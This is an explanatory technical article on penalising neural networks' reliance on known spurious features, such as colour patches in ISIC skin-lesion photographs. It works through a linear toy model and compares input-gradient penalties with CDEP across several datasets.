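# Training neural networks to ignore known spurious features: attribution penalties and style-invariance penalties

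## Spurious features and the idea of a penalty

A neural network trained on labelled examples learns to use whatever properties of the input help it predict the label. Some of these properties, called spurious features, predict the label only in the training data. For example, a network that has seen cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to recognise the grass and the sand, and then fail on a cow in a desert. When researchers know or suspect which feature is spurious, they can add a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. The penalty grows as the network relies more on that feature.

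### The coloured patches

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of skin-lesion photographs, which many groups use to train networks to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from it for *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. Coloured patches, which they identify as colour calibration charts, appear in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and in none of the malignant ones. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) described the same imbalance in *Interpretations are Useful*, but took the patches for sticking plasters.

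A patch has no bearing on whether a lesion is cancerous, but the rule "if there is a patch, answer benign" is correct for every image that contains one, about 41% of the whole collection. Adopting the rule therefore lowers a network's training error, and the training set contains no counterexamples to discourage it. Test images from the same archive contain the same patches, so the rule also improves the network's score on an ordinary test.

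The harm appears only when a patch is beside a malignant lesion, which could easily happen in a clinic, where nobody knows the diagnosis when taking the photograph. Nauta and colleagues simulated this by pasting patches into 361 malignant test images. The network's sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it catches, fell from 0.886 to 0.191.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) observes that classifiers with quite different decision rules can often reach high accuracy on the same data, and training error does not distinguish between them by the criteria a human expert would use. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that models tend to favour the spurious feature when the relevant one is noisier or harder to learn.

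Larger models do not reliably avoid relying on spurious features. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that classify images by matching them to written descriptions. The number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition benchmark. Its correlation with accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was only 0.05 in a test using pictures of cars where both the background and a nearby object could mislead. Curated training data helped much more, with gains of up to 25 percentage points over unfiltered data of similar size.

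### Terms, and who decides what is spurious

A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it where people use the model. A *core feature* has the same relation to the label in all the settings of interest, as we hope the border and pigment of a skin lesion do. A *style feature* is a property whose distribution, given the label, can change between settings, such as brightness, background or image quality. A style feature can also be spurious, as the patch is. But if brightness varies between hospitals and does not help predict the diagnosis in the training set, it is a style feature and not a spurious one. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it is later used on, and relying on a spurious feature does harm under such a shift.

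The images alone don't show which features are spurious. Statisticians use the word for a correlation that is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found very few machine-learning papers that rely on this definition. Researchers call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalise, a human would not use it, or using it does harm. The definition given above is about generalisation, but the other senses also affect decisions about particular features. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts* gives the example of a network that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds by looking at the background. This is a mistake if the user wants to classify birds by their own characteristics, but correct if the user wants to classify them by habitat.

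The case for ignoring rulers in skin photographs is less clear than the case for ignoring patches. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on diagnosing skin conditions across skin tones, notes that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so a ruler correlates with malignancy. That correlation might well persist in a new hospital. A user could still want the network to ignore the ruler, because a second opinion based on the clinician's own suspicion adds little. Someone has to make that judgement and then build it into the training procedure.

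### The general form

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that minimise the prediction error alone. The penalised version minimises

loss(θ) = prediction error(θ) + λ × penalty(θ)

where the penalty rises as the network leans more on the declared feature, and the *penalty weight* λ sets how much it counts against the prediction error. Setting λ = 0 gives the *unpenalised model*, which is the natural baseline. A very large λ brings its own trouble. A network that returns the same output for every input relies on no feature whatever, so most penalties are zero for it, and it is useless. Somebody therefore has to choose λ with an eye on accuracy, ideally accuracy on data where the spurious feature has changed, and such data may not exist.

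A penalty requires a measure of how much the network relies on the spurious feature. One option is an *attribution*, a score for how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The simplest attribution is the *input gradient*, the derivative of the output with respect to each input value. If the gradient is large at a pixel, a small change to that pixel would change the prediction. In the general form given by Rieger and colleagues, an attribution penalty is the distance between the network's attributions and target values that the user supplies. The target for the patch is zero. Another option is to measure how much the output changes when only the style of the input changes, or how much the *representation* changes, meaning the vector of activations in a hidden layer.

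For any such method, it helps to ask what the user declares spurious, what data the user must supply to declare it, and what must be true of the feature for the penalty to work. In the patch example, the user might declare the patch's pixels spurious and supply an outline of the patch in every image (a *mask*). The penalty would then rely on the assumption that the patch influences the network only through the pixels inside the outline.

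### A toy model

A linear model with two inputs illustrates the problem and can be solved exactly by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs are a core feature c = y + noise of variance 1 and a style feature s = y + noise of variance 0.25. The two noise terms are Gaussian and independent of each other and of y. The model predicts the sign of the score w_c·c + w_s·s. Least-squares fitting chooses the weights that minimise the average of (y − w_c·c − w_s·s)².

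The averages this requires are E[c²] = 2, E[s²] = 1.25, and E[cs] = E[cy] = E[sy] = 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives two equations:

2·w_c + w_s = 1

w_c + 1.25·w_s = 1

The solution is w_c = 1/6 and w_s = 4/6. The style feature gets four times the weight because its noise has a quarter of the variance. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) calls this ratio of variances the spurious-core information ratio. The default in its simulations is 100, so a value of 4 is mild.

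For an example with label y, the fitted score is (5/6)·y plus noise of variance 1/36 + (16/36) × 0.25 = 5/36. Its sign is correct with probability Φ(√5) = 98.7%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s becomes −y + noise and c is unchanged, the mean score becomes (1/6 − 4/6)·y = −y/2 with the same noise, and accuracy drops to Φ(−3/√5) = 9.0%. A model that uses only c has accuracy Φ(1) = 84.1% in both settings.

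| Model | w_c | w_s | Squared error in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with s reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| s alone | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| c alone | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Anyone worried about a reversal would want the model in the bottom row, which uses c alone, but it has the highest training error of the three. Its error is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 higher than the unpenalised model's. If a penalty is zero for the model that uses c alone, that model has the lower total loss only when λ times the penalty on the unpenalised model exceeds 1/3.

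The user also gives up 14.6 points of accuracy wherever s still behaves as it did in training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off in a much more general regression setting. In the toy model, the trade improves average accuracy if the chance of meeting a reversed example is above roughly 16%. The threshold would be lower where errors on reversed examples are especially harmful, as with missed cancers.

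### Why not delete the feature, or balance the data?

In the toy model we can simply drop s and refit, but a photograph has no separate column for the spurious feature. Nauta and colleagues tried the nearest equivalent by painting over every patch in the training images with synthetic skin and retraining the network. This helped, but when they pasted patches beside malignant lesions, the retrained network's sensitivity still fell from 0.839 to 0.512. They suggest that the patches were now unlike anything in its training data. Training without patches had not taught the network to ignore them. They also warn that a more sophisticated classifier could use the painted regions as a cue.

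A cruder deletion is to erase everything outside the lesion. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) replaced the background with an average image. The AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, fell from 86.3% to 81.5%. Some of that drop may come from removing shortcuts, which would be welcome. But the skin around a lesion may also hold legitimate evidence, as they point out, and the AUC also fell from 83.5% to 77.1% on a second collection that the network had not trained on.

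Deletion also requires finding all the cues. They labelled seven kinds of artefact by hand, including rulers, hair, ink and dark corners, and each correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. Yet in earlier work, *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019) had trained networks on images with a black box covering the lesion and about 70% of the image. Those networks still scored above the 67% AUC of 157 dermatologists, who saw whole images from a different sample. Removing one artefact would therefore probably have left the networks many other cues.

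In theory, even perfectly clean deletion of a spurious feature can reduce accuracy. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, consider linear regression with fewer examples than features, where many solutions fit exactly and training picks the one with the smallest weights. Let the target be 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature be s = z₁ + αz₂, and let the only training example be z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0. Without s, the smallest solution is 2z₁, which gives z₂ no weight. With s, it is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is near 2, the model with s is nearly perfect and deleting s does harm, but if α is −5, deleting s helps. Whether deletion helps therefore depends on directions in the data that are absent from the training set.

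Khani and Liang also show that removing one spurious feature can make a model rely more on another. The remaining features may also still contain information about the deleted one. When Rieger and colleagues hid defendants' race from a network that predicts reoffending, the share of people it wrongly marked as high-risk was still about twice as large for black defendants (0.44) as for white ones (0.23).

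The remaining option is to balance the data. This works completely in the toy model, because squared error gives s no weight once s is independent of y. Partial balancing helps much less. If s is reversed in one training example out of ten, the weights are 0.33 for c and 0.43 for s, so the style feature still has the larger weight.

The ISIC archive has no malignant image with a patch, so *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) created that group by pasting patches into malignant images. A group here is a combination of label and spurious attribute. A standard remedy for imbalance is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's share of the data, but an empty group has no examples to weight. Weighting can also fail when every group has examples. When Sagawa and colleagues applied it to a hair-colour task on photographs of celebrities,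 the error on the worst group was 25.6% for their smallest network but above 60% for networks large enough to fit every training example.

Collecting the missing images would help, but annotated medical images are expensive, and each suspected feature multiplies the number of groups. Seven yes-or-no artefacts and a two-way diagnosis make 256 groups. Even if spread evenly, the 2,594 ISIC images that Bissoto, Valle and Avila annotated would provide only about ten images per group.

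### Two families of penalty

A penalty leaves the spurious feature in the data and raises the training loss when the network uses it. Ross and colleagues prefer this to removing the feature, partly because people may mark irrelevant inputs imprecisely, in which case removal would also discard useful evidence. For an attribution penalty, the user marks the input values that should not matter, or identifies a direction in a hidden layer along which some human-named property varies. The penalty grows with the importance of those values or that direction to the network's output. For a style-invariance penalty, the user supplies images of the same object under different conditions, a set of transformations, or labels for the suspected attribute. The penalty grows as the output or representation varies with the style. Attribution penalties suit a patch, which the user can outline, while style-invariance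 penalties suit overall brightness, which is difficult to assign to particular pixels, as Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) remark in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*.

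## Penalising input gradients on inputs marked irrelevant

In 2017, Ross and colleagues proposed the simplest attribution penalty, called "right for the right reasons". It keeps the input gradient small at the values the user has marked as irrelevant. Later methods mostly changed the attribution and kept the rest of the loss, as Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) point out in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*.

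### The mask and the loss

Suppose there are N training examples, each with D input values, and K classes. The user supplies a mask A, which is an N × D table of zeros and ones. A_nd = 1 means that input value d is irrelevant to the label of example n. For a skin photograph, the ones would cover the pixels of the patch. An example that nobody has annotated gets a row of zeros. Training then minimises

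L(θ) = Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk·log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here ŷ_nk is the network's predicted probability that example n belongs to class k, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual prediction error for a classifier. The middle term is the penalty, and λ₁ is the penalty weight, called λ from here on. The last term is weight decay, which keeps the parameters small and is also common in ordinary training.

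The penalty for one example uses the derivative of the sum of the K log output probabilities with respect to each input value. Multiplying these derivatives by the mask sets those at unmarked values to zero, and the penalty is the sum of the squares of the rest.

The penalty differentiates a sum of log probabilities rather than the predicted probability itself. Ross and colleagues report that logarithms worked best, and that summing over the classes was slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone. The two-class case suggests a reason. Let z be the network's score and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the probability of the first class. The derivative of p with respect to an input value x is p(1 − p)·∂z/∂x, while the derivative of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p)·∂z/∂x. When the network is 99% confident in the first class, the factor multiplying ∂z/∂x is 0.0099 for the probability and −0.98 for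 the summed logarithms. A penalty on the probability's derivative would therefore have little effect on confident predictions, even if the confidence came entirely from the patch. A network could also lower such a penalty just by becoming more confident. The summed logarithms avoid this, although their derivative is zero at p = 0.5, where the network gives both classes equal probability.

The loss shrinks gradients at irrelevant inputs but does not enlarge them at relevant ones. Even a relevant input should often have a small gradient, because a small change to a clear-cut example should not alter the answer. Nobody knows in advance how large a relevant input's gradient should be, either, whereas zero is a sensible target for an irrelevant input.

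The mask can differ between examples, which is useful when a patch appears in a different place in each photograph. The penalty disappears if A is all zeros, and if A is all ones it discourages sensitivity to every input, which Drucker and Le Cun found in 1992 can improve generalisation.

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) still uses the 2017 loss, applying it to photographs of people. It uses the loss both on its own and combined with extra training images whose backgrounds have been altered. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalise a squared attribution for directions in a hidden layer instead of pixels, in language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

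### Differentiating twice

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter. The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training has to differentiate a derivative. This is called double backpropagation, and *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) notes that it arises whenever the loss contains an input derivative.

Each training step begins with a forward pass, which computes the output. A first backward pass computes the input gradient g, and the program forms the penalty from it. A second backward pass then works back through all of these calculations, including the first backward pass. For one example, it gives the derivative of the penalty with respect to a parameter θ_i, which is

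2 Σ_d A_d · g_d · ∂g_d/∂θ_i

Leaving out the factor λ, the gradient of the penalty with respect to a parameter θ_i is a weighted sum of the mixed derivatives ∂g_d/∂θ_i. These derivatives would fill a table with a row for each input value and a column for each parameter. The network that Ross and colleagues trained on images of digits had 784 inputs and about 41,000 parameters, so the table would have about 32 million entries for every image. The second backward pass computes the weighted sum for all parameters at once without building the table, and takes a small multiple of the computation of an ordinary backward pass. It also needs extra memory, because the program must keep the intermediate values from the first backward pass. Heo and colleagues measured the total running time on ISIC images at 2.3 times that of the unpenalised model.

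Other attribution methods available in 2017 were much slower. LIME, a popular one, alters an input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds per digit image and the gradient took 0.000045 seconds. Ross and colleagues offer these timings only as a rough guide. At those speeds, one pass through 60,000 training images would take about 26 hours with LIME and 3 seconds with gradients.

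The networks in these experiments use ReLU units, which output max(z, 0), so a network's score is piecewise linear, with a constant slope inside each piece and a sudden change of slope at each join. The second backward pass can flatten the piece that contains a training example. But the penalty does not depend on how near the next join is or on the slope beyond it, which is a serious weakness.

### The penalty in the toy model

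In the toy model of the previous section, the score is w_c·c + w_s·s. Its derivative with respect to the style feature s is w_s for every example. The toy model has no class probabilities, so the natural penalty is the square of this derivative, and the loss is the average squared error plus λ·w_s². Only the second of the two equations for the weights changes:

2·w_c + w_s = 1

w_c + (1.25 + λ)·w_s = 1

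The first equation gives w_c = (1 − w_s)/2. Substituting this into the second gives w_s = 0.5/(0.75 + λ).

| λ | w_c | w_s | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with s reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.286 | 95.3% | 57.4% |
| 10 | 0.477 | 0.047 | 86.4% | 81.6% |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.005 | 84.4% | 83.9% |

The weight on s shrinks steadily as λ grows but never reaches zero. At λ = 0.75 the two weights are equal, and accuracy with s reversed is exactly 50%. By λ = 10 the model is close to one that uses c alone, and it loses most of the accuracy that s provided in training.

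If the user marks s in only a fraction q of the examples, the penalty becomes qλ·w_s², so marking a tenth of the examples with λ = 10 has the same effect as marking all of them with λ = 1. A few annotations are enough for a linear model because its gradient is the same at every input. A neural network's gradient varies from one example to the next, so shrinking it at the annotated examples may not shrink it at the others.

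### Experiments

Ross and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that each contained a known alternative rule. They used a small fully connected network, with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and in most cases set λ to 1,000.

The first dataset consists of 5 × 5 pixel colour images. Two rules separate the classes perfectly. In class 1, the four corner pixels are all the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row are all different colours, while in class 2 neither is true. The unpenalised network learned the corner rule every time. With the corners marked as irrelevant, it learned the other rule. The penalty can therefore lead training to a solution it would not otherwise find, even though both solutions fit the data equally well. Between these two extremes, the network used a mixture of both rules across a wide range of settings.

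The switch required about 1,000 annotated images (5% of the data), but 50 (0.2%) were enough when every training batch included some of them. With batches of 256 images, if 50 annotated images are scattered at random among 20,000 or more, over half of the batches will contain none, and nothing in those batches will discourage the corner rule. When annotations are few, it therefore helps to include some in every batch.

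A mask can also reduce or increase the amount of training data needed. When they marked every pixel except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Marking only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. They suggest that the remaining rule is harder to learn because there are 24 ways for three pixels to all differ, but only 4 ways for four corners to match.

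The second dataset, Iris-Cancer, joins two well-known tables. Each of its 100 rows has 4 measurements of a flower and 30 of a breast tumour, and the species of flower always matches the class of tumour. Averaged over 350 random splits of the data, the unpenalised network had a test accuracy of 92%, which fell to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test set. When the network was trained with the penalty and those measurements were marked irrelevant, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them. A user could simply delete the four flower columns from the table, so this experiment checks that the penalty works but doesn't show a case where it is needed.

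Decoy MNIST is closer to the problem of the patches. It is based on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on which the same network has a test accuracy of 96%. Each image in Decoy MNIST has a 4 × 4 grey square added to a randomly chosen corner. In the training set, the square's shade is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, from white for 0 to nearly black for 9. In the test set, the shade is random. Without the penalty, the network's accuracy was 99.6% on the training set and 55% on the test set. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as on the original MNIST.

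Later tests found less complete gains. In Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, the penalty raised average accuracy on Decoy MNIST from 63.9% to 92.2%, and accuracy on the worst group from 22.4% to 85.4%. Heo and colleagues built a harder version, in which the decoy fills half of the image and randomly swaps sides with the digit. There, the penalty raised accuracy from 15.1%, barely better than guessing, to 72.5%, but accuracy on the worst digit was only 46.2%.

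Heo and colleagues also tried the penalty on the ISIC photographs, using masks that covered the patches. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on malignant lesions fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. The malignant images have no patches, so the two accuracies together measure how well the network separates the classes when no patch is present. Their mean fell slightly, from about 68% to 65%. The penalty seems mainly to have made the network classify more lesions as benign. However, the figures are averages of only three training runs, and accuracy on malignant lesions had a standard deviation of 11 points across those runs.

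### Choosing the penalty weight

Practitioners usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. This fails if the validation data contain the same spurious feature, because ignoring the feature then lowers validation accuracy. In the toy model, this procedure would always give λ = 0.

Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the penalty term and the cross-entropy are about the same size. In their test, accuracy was highest when the two terms were similar in size at the start of training, though a tenfold gap between them had little effect on accuracy. When λ was much too large, the cross-entropy was negligible compared with the penalty, and the network did no better than guessing.

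This rule needs no data free of the spurious feature, but equal terms do not guarantee that the feature has lost its influence. In the toy model, the squared error at the unpenalised solution is 1/6 and the penalty term is λ·4/9, so the two are equal at λ = 0.375. Training with that value gives an accuracy of only 32% with s reversed, which is worse than guessing. Comparing the terms at the start of training, as in the original test, would give a different λ that depends on the starting weights.

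For their version of Decoy MNIST, Heo and colleagues had validation images in which the decoy no longer matched the digit, so they could choose the settings by accuracy. Average accuracy ranged from 39% to 64% as they varied λ between 5 and 1,000. The ISIC archive has no comparable validation images, so someone working with it would have to use the rule of thumb or create such images by pasting patches into malignant ones.

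### Searching for other rules without a mask

Sometimes nobody knows which inputs to mark. For this case, Ross and colleagues describe a procedure they call find-another-explanation, which takes the masks from the network's own gradients:

1. Train an unpenalised model.
2. For each example, mark the input values whose gradient is at least a fraction of the largest one. They often used 0.67 as the fraction.
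3. Train a new model with this mask.
4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the mask, and repeat.

The procedure ends when accuracy drops or the gradients stop changing. An expert can then inspect the models and choose the one whose reasons seem best.

The procedure works in the toy model. The unpenalised weights are 1/6 for c and 4/6 for s, so the gradient for c is a quarter of the largest and falls below the cut-off. The mask therefore covers s alone, and with a large enough λ the second model relies almost entirely on c. However, the procedure does not identify c as the core feature. If c had been the less noisy of the two, the first model would have relied mainly on c and the second on s. The expert's judgement is still needed, but after training and for a handful of models instead of thousands of images.

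On the coloured images, the second model found the top-middle rule without any annotation. The third had no rule left to find and did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition recovered the baseline accuracy, although by the last repetition the network had in some cases started using the grey squares again. On Iris-Cancer, the later models had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy than the first. The results were less clear on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, where the most influential words changed from one model to the next but test accuracy was unstable.

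The search can also fail on very simple data. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, gives the example of two classes of points in a plane, one with both coordinates positive and the other with both negative. Either coordinate is enough to classify every point, so the search should find two quite different models. But the first network learns a diagonal boundary that uses both coordinates equally. Both gradients are large everywhere, so every entry in the mask is one and no unpenalised input is left for the next model. Ross proposes training several models at the same time for such cases.

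### When a small gradient is misleading

The penalty works only if the spurious feature occupies input positions that the user can mark, which rules out features such as overall brightness but not a patch. The marked positions must also contain no core evidence. If a patch overlaps the edge of a lesion, the penalty discourages the network from using that part of the edge. Later sections discuss the method's subsequent failures on colour and X-ray data.

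The penalty also assumes that a small gradient means the network makes little use of an input, which can be false even when the mask is perfect. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient can be zero far from the decision boundary, where a small change to the input makes no difference but a large one might.

For example, suppose that s takes only two values, +1 when a patch is present and −1 when it is absent. Two ReLU units are enough to compute

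h(s) = 10·max(s + 0.1, 0) − 10·max(s − 0.1, 0) − 1

This function is −1 whenever s is below −0.1 and +1 whenever s is above 0.1, with a steep slope in between. It equals s on every training example, so a network can use h(s) in place of s and make the same predictions. But the slope of h is zero at −1 and +1, so the penalty is zero for any λ, even though the network relies on the patch as much as before. Taking logarithms of the output doesn't help, because the flat regions are in the hidden units.

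Real patches raise the same difficulty. A small gradient at a patch's pixels means that slightly recolouring the patch would not change the diagnosis. But the harm comes when a whole patch appears beside a malignant lesion, which is a large change. Photographs without patches do not help either, because their masks are empty, so the penalty does not apply to them.

Heo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a small network on points in a plane, with the vertical coordinate marked as irrelevant. Without weight decay, the decision boundary was nearly vertical close to the training points, as the penalty requires, but it curved elsewhere, so the prediction still depended on the vertical coordinate. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. They also analysed ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose gradients with respect to the marked inputs are zero for every training example.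 Changing the marked inputs can still change the output, by an amount that grows with the size of the change and with the squared size of the weights.

The weight-decay term may be more important than it looks. Ghitu and colleagues varied weight decay and the share of images with masks on Decoy MNIST. Accuracy under the gradient penalty dropped quickly as weight decay moved away from its best value, but hardly changed with the share of masks. They suspect that in many earlier methods weight decay was the main source of robustness to spurious features, or at least necessary for it.

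Unlike the mask, weight decay does not distinguish between spurious and core features. Heo and colleagues measured the gradients of their best penalised network on the harder version of Decoy MNIST. The typical gradient on the decoy half of the image was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit half. Much of the apparent success in shrinking the decoy's gradient was because the network had become less sensitive to the whole image.

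## Penalising other measures of feature importance

The input gradient can be zero at a patch even when the patch determines the diagnosis, so researchers have replaced the gradient with other measures of importance. Some of these let the user specify things that a pixel mask cannot express, and the measures vary widely in how much computation they need.

The function h(s) from the previous section is a useful test for other measures of feature importance. It rises from −1 to +1 between s = −0.1 and s = 0.1, so its gradient is zero at both values that s takes, +1 with a patch and −1 without one.

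### Splitting the output in two

Rieger and colleagues proposed contextual decomposition explanation penalization, or CDEP. It builds on contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues devised in 2018 for networks that read text and Singh and colleagues extended to image networks. The user picks a group of input values, such as all the pixels of a patch. The method then splits the network's class scores g(x), before the softmax that turns them into probabilities, into two parts:

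g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

β(x) is the contribution of the group and γ(x) is everything else. At the input, β holds the values in the group and γ holds the remaining values. Each layer passes both parts on by fixed rules:

- A linear or convolutional layer multiplies both parts by its weights W. It divides its bias between them in proportion to the sizes of Wβ and Wγ.
- A ReLU unit turns β into max(β, 0). The rest of its output, max(β + γ, 0) − max(β, 0), goes to γ.

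Suppose the score is c + h(s), and a photograph with a patch has c = 1. The two hidden units inside h receive only s, so their outputs of 1.1 and 0.9 belong entirely to β. The output layer multiplies them by 10 and −10, which adds 2 to β, while c adds 1 to γ. The final bias of −1 is split two to one between β and γ, leaving β = 4/3 and γ = 2/3. The gradient with respect to s is zero here but β is not, so a penalty on β can discourage the network from using the patch.

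The ReLU rule can also miss an influence that the gradient reveals. For example, a patch might suppress a unit that responds to signs of malignancy, with the unit's output given by max(2c − s, 0). When c = 1, the output is 3 without a patch and 1 with one. With the patch present, β = max(−1, 0) = 0, so this unit adds nothing to the penalty, even though the gradient with respect to s is −1. So neither penalty is strictly stronger than the other.

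The CDEP loss is

cross-entropy + λ Σ_i Σ_S ‖β(x_i, S) − t_i,S‖₁

where S runs over the groups the user has chosen for example i, and t is the importance each group should have. Before the comparison, a softmax puts the scores on the scale of probabilities. For a patch, the target is zero importance.

The target importance need not be zero, so the penalty can also increase a feature's importance, which a gradient penalty that only pushes importance towards zero cannot do. In predicting reoffending, where hiding defendants' race had barely helped, Rieger and colleagues used the penalty to make the network place more importance on race and its interactions with other features. The share of people the network wrongly marked as high-risk fell from 0.47 to 0.39 for black defendants and from 0.22 to 0.20 for white defendants, with no loss of accuracy.

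### What CDEP costs

The network computes β during the forward pass, so the penalty contains no derivative and training needs only ordinary backpropagation. Rieger and colleagues argue that CDEP therefore needs far fewer computing resources than gradient penalties. Their argument is strongest for a pretrained network whose early layers stay frozen, because the program can run the decomposition through those layers once and store the result.

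CDEP loses this advantage when no layers are frozen. In the CDEP paper's timings on Decoy MNIST, a set of digits with a grey square in one corner, an epoch took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 4.7 with no penalty. CDEP also used the most memory. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, trained every layer of VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, on the skin photographs. CDEP was slower than both the gradient penalty and their own method, and their graphics card could hold only four images per batch. They were promoting a competing method, but CDEP was also slower than the gradient penalty in the Decoy MNIST timings.

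CDEP also needs a hand-written rule for each type of layer, which makes it hard to apply to some architectures. It is efficient only for a few groups of input values, because scoring each of d values separately takes d extra forward passes.

### Colour and single pixels

ColorMNIST is a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour during training and the colours are inverted at test time. A network trained without a penalty gets 0.2% of the test digits right, far below the 10% it would get by guessing, because it classifies by colour and ignores shape.

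A pixel mask cannot separate a digit's colour from its shape, because the same pixels carry both. Marking those pixels as irrelevant also discourages the network from using the shape, and leaving them unmarked has no effect. The colour depends on the relative red, green and blue values at each pixel, while the shape depends on which pixels are bright.

Rieger and colleagues instead applied CDEP to single pixels, setting the target importance of each to zero. A single pixel can reveal the colour, but recognising a shape takes many pixels together. To save computation, they penalised only a sample of pixels in each batch, drawn from the places where digits usually appear.

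This replaces the statement "these pixels are irrelevant" with the assumption that the spurious feature can be detected from a single pixel and the core feature cannot. Even for digits, this is only roughly true. A linear classifier only adds up single-pixel contributions, yet it can recognise about nine in ten ordinary MNIST digits, so the penalty also discards some evidence about shape. The assumption would be wrong for a spurious texture, which involves several pixels at once.

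| Penalty | ColorMNIST accuracy | Decoy MNIST accuracy | Skin lesions without patches, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.87 |
| Input gradient | 0.2% | 99.0% | 0.75 |
| Expected gradients | 10.0% | 97.8% | not run |
| CDEP | 31.0% | 97.2% | 0.89 |

CDEP was the only method to beat guessing on ColorMNIST. The 10.0% for expected gradients, the method of Erion and colleagues, came from networks that gave the same answer for every image. But CDEP's 31% is still a poor score for digit recognition, and Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images to greyscale would remove the problem. On Decoy MNIST, where a mask does describe the spurious feature, all three penalties worked, and the simplest did slightly better than the others.

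### Skin lesions and injected words

For the skin photographs, Rieger and colleagues trained only the last, fully connected layers of a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet. They penalised the patches as groups of pixels. On test images without patches, CDEP raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 and the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, from 0.56 to 0.61.

The gain is small, and simply leaving every image with a patch out of the training set achieved much of it, with an AUC of 0.88 and an F1 score of 0.59. The test also contained no malignant lesions with patches, the cases in which relying on patches causes harm. Both networks, with and without CDEP, had learnt to use rulers, which appear in roughly 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones.

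The gradient penalty's score of 0.75 is weak evidence against the method. Memory limits forced a batch size of 16 and a low learning rate, and prevented a wide search over settings. A gradient penalty with a tiny λ should behave much like no penalty, so a score this far below the 0.87 achieved without one probably reflects the settings at least as much as the method.

Heo and colleagues used a smaller network without pretraining and found no such gap. Accuracy on the worst group of skin images was 60.9% with CDEP, 60.2% with the gradient penalty and 55.9% with neither. Like the gradient penalty, CDEP mainly shifted errors from one class to the other. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 72.1%, while accuracy on malignant lesions fell from 79.6% to 62.2%. On their harder version of Decoy MNIST, CDEP did no better than the unpenalised network.

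The method worked better on text. Rieger and colleagues planted spurious words in film reviews and trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They then tested it on reviews where the planted words no longer matched the sentiment.

| Spurious words in training | Share of reviews affected | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with CDEP |
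|---|---|---|---|
| "text" in positive reviews, "video" in negative | all | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "a" in positive reviews, "the" in negative | 27% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" in positive reviews, "he" in negative | about 2% | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The accuracies in the last row are for the test sentences that contain one of the pronouns. The penalty therefore helped even when the spurious words were rare. Rieger and colleagues did not test a gradient penalty on these reviews, so the experiment does not show whether the decomposition was necessary.

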